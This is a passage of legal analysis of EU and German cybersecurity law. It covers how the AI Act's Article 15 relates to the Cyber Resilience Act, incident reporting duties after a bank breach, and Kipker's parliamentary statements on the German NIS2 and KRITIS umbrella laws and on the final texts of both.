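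The credit-scoring vendor can also use the CRA to show that its product is secure. Under Article 12 of that law, a high-risk AI system that is also a product with digital elements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement of Article 15 if it meets the CRA's requirements for the product and for handling vulnerabilities. The vendor's declaration of conformity must also show that the product provides the level of protection Article 15 requires. This route does not cover accuracy or robustness.

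The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) illustrates the rule with recruiting software that ranks job applicants. The software is high-risk under the AI Act and a connected product under the CRA, so its maker goes through one conformity assessment that covers both. The same reasoning applies to credit-scoring software. The AI Act lets providers of such software do the assessment themselves, so the bank should not assume that an independent body has examined it.

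Taylor Wessing's example runs on a cloud platform, so it is less certain whether the CRA applies. The CRA covers a manufacturer's cloud service if a product cannot perform one of its functions without that service, but it may not cover a service that customers use only through a web browser. The bank in this section installed the software on its own servers, which makes its case much clearer.

Article 12 solves some of the problems that Nolte and colleagues identified. The CRA is more specific than Article 15 about matters such as access control, encryption and updates, and it requires the manufacturer to have a process for handling vulnerabilities. But these are general software requirements. A vendor could meet most of them without checking whether someone had poisoned its training data, which is why the separate proof about Article 15 matters.

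The CRA can also apply to AI that is not high-risk, as the law firm SKW Schwarz's *Outlook on the Relationship Between AI Systems and the Proposed Cyber Resilience* noted before the EU adopted the law. The CRA could therefore cover a chatbot app on the bank's computers, although the shortcut to Article 15 would be irrelevant to it. According to CMS, another law firm, it makes little legal difference whether a manufacturer builds its product on a commercial model or an open one.

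Kipker has touched on the connection between the AI Act and the CRA but is not known to have analysed it. In *Einführung in den CRA*, slides for the standards organisation DKE, Kipker (2023) called the draft CRA the "Spinne im Netz" (spider in the web) because it had links to so many other EU laws. He listed the AI Act, NIS2 and the rules on machinery among them. He did not explain in the slides how compliance with one law could count as compliance with another, although the Commission's 2022 draft of the CRA already contained such a rule for high-risk AI.

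### A breach at the bank

Now suppose that attackers exploit a flaw in the credit-scoring software and copy the data of thousands of loan applicants. The bank and its German vendor may have to make the following reports:

| Who reports | To whom | First deadline | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | BaFin, the German financial regulator | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | DORA |
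| Bank | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of it, unless a risk to people is unlikely | GDPR |
| Bank | Affected customers | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high or the incident affects their financial interests | GDPR, DORA |
| Vendor | BSI and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared platform | 24 hours after learning that attackers are exploiting the flaw | CRA |

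The vendor's reporting duty already applies, but the CRA's main requirements do not yet. If the vendor also operates the software for the bank, it may be a managed service provider under NIS2, and would then have to report its own significant incidents to the BSI.

A data theft alone does not necessarily trigger a report under the AI Act. If the attackers also altered the model so that it unlawfully discriminated against some applicants, the alteration could be a "serious incident". Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank would have to inform the vendor and the supervisory authority of it immediately. The vendor would have to report it within 15 days.

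Kipker had criticised this kind of duplication before DORA took effect. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie*, a statement to the Bundestag's interior committee on the German NIS2 bill, Kipker (2024) welcomed the plan for a joint reporting point for NIS2 and the KRITIS umbrella act. He wanted to extend it to other authorities, such as BaFin and the Bundesnetzagentur, and possibly to the data protection authorities. A company would report once, and the reporting point would forward the information to all the responsible authorities. He argued that companies could no longer reasonably be expected to work out which channel applied while meeting several sets of formal requirements. He also argued that simpler reporting would make the duty more acceptable to them and get information to the right authority sooner.

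DORA already removes some duplicate reporting for banks. A bank reports an incident to BaFin, which passes the report on to the BSI, so the bank does not have to report it again under NIS2. The main remaining duplication is between reports to BaFin and reports to the data protection authority, and Kipker was most tentative about this part of the proposal. A joint form would also have to serve different purposes. BaFin needs to know whether the bank can keep operating, while the data protection authority needs to know whose data the attackers took and what could happen to those people.

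Centralised reporting also puts sensitive information in one place. Kipker recognised this risk in the same statement and asked for a clear rule that the BSI may use and share reported information only to improve security, because the interior ministry, which oversees the BSI, is also responsible for police and intelligence services.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a similar solution for the whole EU. Companies would submit reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and other laws through a single entry point run by ENISA. This would help a bank with branches in several countries more than a German reporting point could. Kipker had also called for easier reporting by multinational companies, but he didn't say how it should work.

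His other proposal was that the law should make the BSI and BaFin coordinate and settle any overlap in their responsibilities that a financial company brought to their attention. The NIS2 bill required the BSI to cooperate and exchange information with BaFin, but Kipker thought this was too weak because unclear boundaries between the two were already causing companies extra work and legal uncertainty. Under his proposal, a bank whose IT subsidiary also serves outside customers, for example, could ask which authority's requirements the subsidiary should follow. The proposal set no deadline for an answer and did not say who would decide if the BSI and BaFin, which answer to different ministries, disagreed.

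## Kipker's evidence to the German parliament on NIS2 and critical infrastructure

Kipker's proposals for simpler incident reporting were part of a long section-by-section statement on the German NIS2 bill. He dated it 31 October 2024, two weeks after the EU's deadline for national NIS2 laws. The Bundestag's interior committee heard him and other experts on 4 November. The governing coalition collapsed two days later, and the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended.

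The new government sent the Bundestag a revised bill in September 2025. The Bundestag amended and passed it on 13 November, and it came into force on 6 December, nearly fourteen months late. Companies had until 6 March 2026 to register, according to National Law Review's *New Cybersecurity Regulations in Germany* (2026). In June 2026 Taylor Wessing (2026) wrote that the law applied to companies in 18 sectors.

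### Objections to the 2024 bill

Kipker first complained that Germany could have been working on the law for almost two years, yet the bill repeated weaknesses that experts had pointed out in 2023. He thought the government should have used that time to agree common security standards with the German states (Länder). Instead, the rules still varied in force between levels of government.

Kipker wrote that NIS2 requires uniform standards even in a federal country. That overstates the requirement, because the directive covers central government and some regional authorities but lets each member state decide whether to include local ones. Common standards would still make sense, since attackers who cannot get into a ministry may try a local authority instead.

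His main criticism was of the BSI's place under the interior ministry. Police and intelligence services under the same ministry may want to keep a reported security flaw open to get into a suspect's phone. The bill gave the BSI many new powers without resolving this conflict. Kipker had presented possible solutions to a working group on the BSI in September 2023. In an article he wrote with Mayr that year, he set out legal options for different degrees of independence.

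He also wanted to limit the BSI's help to the police. In his view, it should be allowed to help solve cybercrimes, for example, but not to help investigators secretly search computers with spyware, a subject of his early work.

One argument against full independence is that a minister answers to parliament for what a subordinate authority does, and German constitutional law allows exceptions only for good reasons. But Article 31 of NIS2 supports Kipker on one point, because it requires authorities to have operational independence from the public bodies they supervise, and the BSI checks the interior ministry's security.

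Kipker also saw no reason for the bill's new terms. NIS2 divides organisations into "essential" and "important" ones. The bill called them "particularly important" and "important" and added a further group, operators of critical facilities. He thought this group was unnecessary because every organisation already had to match its security measures to its own risks.

Finally, he objected to weaker duties for much of the federal administration. The bill required the chancellery and the ministries to follow IT-Grundschutz, the BSI's detailed method for securing an organisation, but other federal authorities only had to meet the BSI's minimum standards. Kipker argued that foreign spies were more interested in many state bodies than in some of the medium-sized companies that NIS2 newly covered. But he also corrected critics who suggested that federal authorities would have almost no duties.

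Other experts at the hearing agreed with Kipker on this point. According to the Bundestag's summary, Timo Kob of the security consultancy HiSolutions called the bill a law for weakening cybersecurity. BSI president Claudia Plattner and Felix Kuhlenkamp of the digital industry association Bitkom warned that the state would lose credibility if it did not do what it demanded of companies. Sven Herpig of the think tank interface shared Kipker's criticism of fragmented rules and complained that the bill did nothing to make the BSI more independent.

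### The list of measures in section 30

Kipker's most unusual objection was to section 30, the core of the bill for companies. Its first paragraph requires them to manage their cyber risks with suitable and proportionate measures. The second paragraph, which closely follows Article 21 of NIS2, lists what those measures must include:

- policies for risk analysis and IT security
- incident handling
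- backups, recovery and crisis management
- supply chain security
- security when buying, developing and maintaining systems
- procedures for checking whether the measures work
- basic cyber hygiene and training
- rules on cryptography
- staff security, access control and an overview of equipment
- multi-factor authentication and secure communications, where appropriate

Kipker called the list misleading and impractical because it draws attention to individual measures, some of which do not suit every company, and gives the impression that a company can comply by buying the right products. In his view, the priority should be a security management system, in which the company assesses its own risks and then chooses its measures. A company that starts with the list might buy an expensive login system and not notice that its most important machine runs on software without updates. He also criticised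 undefined terms such as "cyber hygiene", which left companies unsure what the law required beyond the other items.

Unnecessary compliance work would be expensive. The German federal government's revised bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie und zur Regelung wesentlicher Grundzüge* (2025), put the cost to business at about €2.3 billion a year, plus a one-time cost of €2.2 billion. It also estimated that the law would prevent €3.6 billion of damage a year, but this figure simply assumes that the law will prevent half of the damage from cyberattacks at the companies it covers.

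Kipker proposed dropping the list and relying on the general duty in the first paragraph, interpreted in conformity with EU law. Article 21 leaves little room for that, because under it the measures "shall include at least" the ten items. Germany had to make every item binding, though it did not have to copy the directive's wording. If German courts interpreted the general duty in conformity with Article 21, all ten items would still apply, but companies would have to look them up in the directive. Otherwise, Germany would be in breach of EU law.

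Fines make the problem worse. A particularly important company that fails to take the required measures can be fined up to €10 million, or up to 2% of worldwide turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. The law should specify what a company must do to avoid such a penalty.

Kipker pointed out that some other member states do not refer to the list in their laws and leave the details to lower-level rules. That is a good argument for moving the list into a binding regulation, where the government could explain and update it more easily, but not for having no list. He was also stricter about EU law elsewhere in the same statement. When critics said the bill covered too many companies, he replied that Germany could not narrow its scope without breaching the directive.

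Kipker's fear about products concerned how companies read the list, and a salesperson can easily turn one item into a promise of compliance. The text itself only weakly supports that fear, because risk analysis and checks on whether measures work are parts of a security management system, and only a few items, such as multi-factor authentication, are products a company can buy. He was also right that the duties are vague. The directive's preamble gives examples of cyber hygiene, such as software updates. An EU regulation from October 2024 spells out the measures for cloud providers and certain other digital businesses, but EU law has no comparable guide for food manufacturers.

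His argument is stronger against section 31, which requires operators of critical facilities to use systems that detect attacks. He asked why the law should single out this measure when it is expensive and other measures may matter more to a particular operator. NIS2 contains no such requirement, so Germany could have dropped it, but kept it.

### What the final law changed

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie und zur Regelung wesentlicher Grundzüge des Informationssicherheitsmanagements* (2025) records the amendments of 13 November and shows mixed results for Kipker.

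| Kipker's demand in 2024 | Law in force since December 2025 |
|---|---|
| The BSI should work on a scientific and technical basis towards everyone, not only the ministries | Met |
| More independence for the BSI | Not met; it still belongs to the interior ministry |
| Security standards for federal bodies at least as strict as those for companies | Largely met; IT-Grundschutz applies across the federal administration, with exceptions for the armed forces and the Foreign Office's systems abroad |
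| A federal security coordinator with real powers and independence | Partly met |
| Use of reported security flaws only to improve security | Partly met |
| EU terms in place of new German ones | Not met |
| No list of measures in section 30 | Not met |

The Bundestag made the head of the BSI the federal coordinator for information security, as Plattner had wanted and Haya Schulmann of Goethe University Frankfurt had requested at the hearing. Kipker had left open where the coordinator should sit, but warned against a staff unit without powers. The coordinator reports directly to Bundestag committees twice a year and takes part in all bills that affect information security, but has no veto. The digital ministry supervises the BSI in this role, while the interior ministry still supervises its other work. The BSI therefore now answers to two ministries, although Kipker had argued for its independence.

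The rule on security flaws is closer to his proposal. The BSI must immediately pass a reported flaw to the manufacturer to fix, unless the flaw is already public. It must also publish a description of its procedure on 6 December 2026. The amended section does not contain the explicit ban Kipker wanted on using such reports to exploit flaws.

Kipker's influence on the outcome is hard to judge. Most of the witnesses had asked for the change affecting federal authorities, and his objection to the list in section 30, which he made largely on his own, had no effect. By November 2025 he was calling for a constitutional amendment to strengthen the BSI.

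### The KRITIS umbrella act

Germany was even slower to implement the directive on critical entities, which had the same deadline. The European Commission had already started infringement proceedings when the Bundestag passed the KRITIS umbrella act on 29 January 2026, as Bitkom (2026) noted. The act came into force on 17 March.

In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557*, dated 27 November, Kipker (2025) called the bill an important but incomplete step. He argued that it barely specified which measures operators should take. Most of it set out which authorities could later issue regulations, so a waterworks could not tell how much to invest in fences or guards. Some of the minimum rules were not due to take effect until 2030. He also said the bill lacked requirements for dealing with drones and binding rules on background checks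 and qualifications for staff and contractors.

The bill also left out most of the public administration. It covered the federal chancellery and ministries but not lower federal authorities, the Länder or local government. The ministries could also block minimum requirements for themselves by withholding consent. Kipker wanted the bill to cover all of these bodies and the Bundestag.

The bill also fitted poorly with NIS2, although many operators must follow both laws. It used different terms and kept other reporting duties in place. The German NIS2 law requires managers to attend training, whereas the umbrella act imposes no such duty and leaves their liability mostly to existing company law. Kipker feared that companies would therefore treat physical protection as less important than cybersecurity.

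Kipker also criticised the usual threshold, under which a facility generally counts as critical if it supplies at least 500,000 people. Germany has used this figure since its first IT Security Act without systematically checking whether it is right. If a waterworks that supplies 300,000 people fails, other suppliers may not be able to replace it. He wanted research in each sector on how large a failure others could make up for, and expected the threshold to fall considerably.

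The final text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557 und zur Stärkung der Resilienz* (2026), keeps the threshold, the narrow coverage of public administration and the ministries' right to withhold consent. It also includes some of what Kipker wanted. The Federal Office of Civil Protection and Disaster Assistance (BBK) must send operators regular reports on the state of critical facilities, and authorities may not process personal data if anonymised data would serve equally well. One sign of the haste is that the act, published in March 2026, requires the BBK to provide templates for resilience plans by January 2026.

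Kipker called the proposed fines, at most €500,000, too low to influence a large operator. The final act raises the maximum to €1 million, but only for operators that defy an order to hand over the information needed to decide whether a facility is critical. An operator that ignores an order to fix a security defect can be fined at most €200,000, and the act sets no fine for failing to report an incident. Under the German NIS2 law, a particularly important company can be fined up to €10 million for failing to report. Kipker's criticism therefore still applies to the final act. The interior ministry must review the fines and the threshold two years after the act came into force.

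### Too many measures in one law, too few in the other

Kipker criticised the NIS2 bill for listing measures and the umbrella act for not setting out enough of them. These criticisms look inconsistent, particularly as the umbrella act does what he had recommended a year earlier. It requires operators to analyse their risks and choose proportionate measures, and gives examples of what these "may" include, such as fences, access controls and emergency power.

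The best explanation is that IT security had common standards that physical protection lacked. Companies can build a security management system for their IT using IT-Grundschutz or the international standard ISO 27001, and auditors know how to check the result, so a general duty to manage risk has a fairly clear meaning. Schmidt (2026) writes that the umbrella act creates the first cross-sector minimum standards for the physical protection of critical facilities. Telling operators to choose for themselves gives them less guidance where there is little established practice.

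Kipker was also concerned with legal certainty in both statements. In 2024 he criticised the list partly because its terms were undefined, and in 2025 he criticised duties whose content would only become clear in later regulations. His preferred structure for the umbrella act follows a crisis from prevention to recovery, so it resembles a management process more than a list.

This explanation leaves some contradictions unresolved. Binding rules on drones could lead a small waterworks to buy a detection system it does not need, which is what he feared from section 30. He also argued that operators should focus their risk analyses on dangers they can control, because defence against hostile states is mainly the government's job. Yet he wanted operators to prepare for drones, which he described as an established tool of states as well as other attackers.

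He also judged the umbrella act less fairly against EU law than he had the NIS2 bill. He said the act fell short of the directive on critical entities because it set few concrete measures. But Article 13 of that directive also sets goals, and mentions fences, detection equipment and access controls only as things to consider. In 2024 he had acknowledged that the list in section 30 of the NIS2 bill came from EU law, and the umbrella act's vagueness partly did too.

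A law that satisfied both statements would require every organisation to run a security management system. It would also set a short, clearly defined minimum and leave technical details to binding regulations. Article 21 of NIS2 already comes fairly close to meeting the first two conditions. Kipker would have had a stronger case in 2024 if he had asked the Bundestag to define the list better.

### Foreign suppliers

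Kipker gave several reasons why supply chains matter for cybersecurity in the foreword to the second edition of his handbook. Nobody can build the components that control important systems without imported hardware. Imported parts can contain security flaws, and foreign law can apply to a product even after a German company has installed it. He added that states were tightening their cybersecurity laws, sometimes with considerable effects beyond their borders.

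In his 2025 statement, Kipker responded to this concern by demanding that Germany strengthen its digital sovereignty, prefer trustworthy and, if possible, open technology, and avoid suppliers when it cannot sufficiently rule out data flows to countries outside the EU. He named no company or country. Taken literally, the last condition could exclude the large American cloud providers, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that these companies store abroad. It would also be stricter than the GDPR, which allows such transfers under certain conditions.

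Section 41 of the German NIS2 law allows the interior ministry to ban operators of critical facilities from using a manufacturer's critical components if they are likely to endanger public order or security. The ministry can consider whether a foreign government controls the manufacturer or can oblige it to cooperate with state authorities. China's cybersecurity law, which Kipker has followed since the 2015 draft, imposes such a duty on network operators, who must assist the police and state security authorities. The ministry may also consider whether using the component is in line with the security interests of Germany, the EU and NATO, which makes a ban on an American manufacturer less likely.

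In 2024 Kipker commented on the definition of critical components but not on the power to ban them. He wanted regulations to specify which components are critical, without tying them to critical facilities. The final law leaves that choice to regulations, but it still ties the components to critical facilities and covers only IT products. A hospital's foreign cloud service, which Kipker's test for data flows could exclude, may therefore fall outside section 41.
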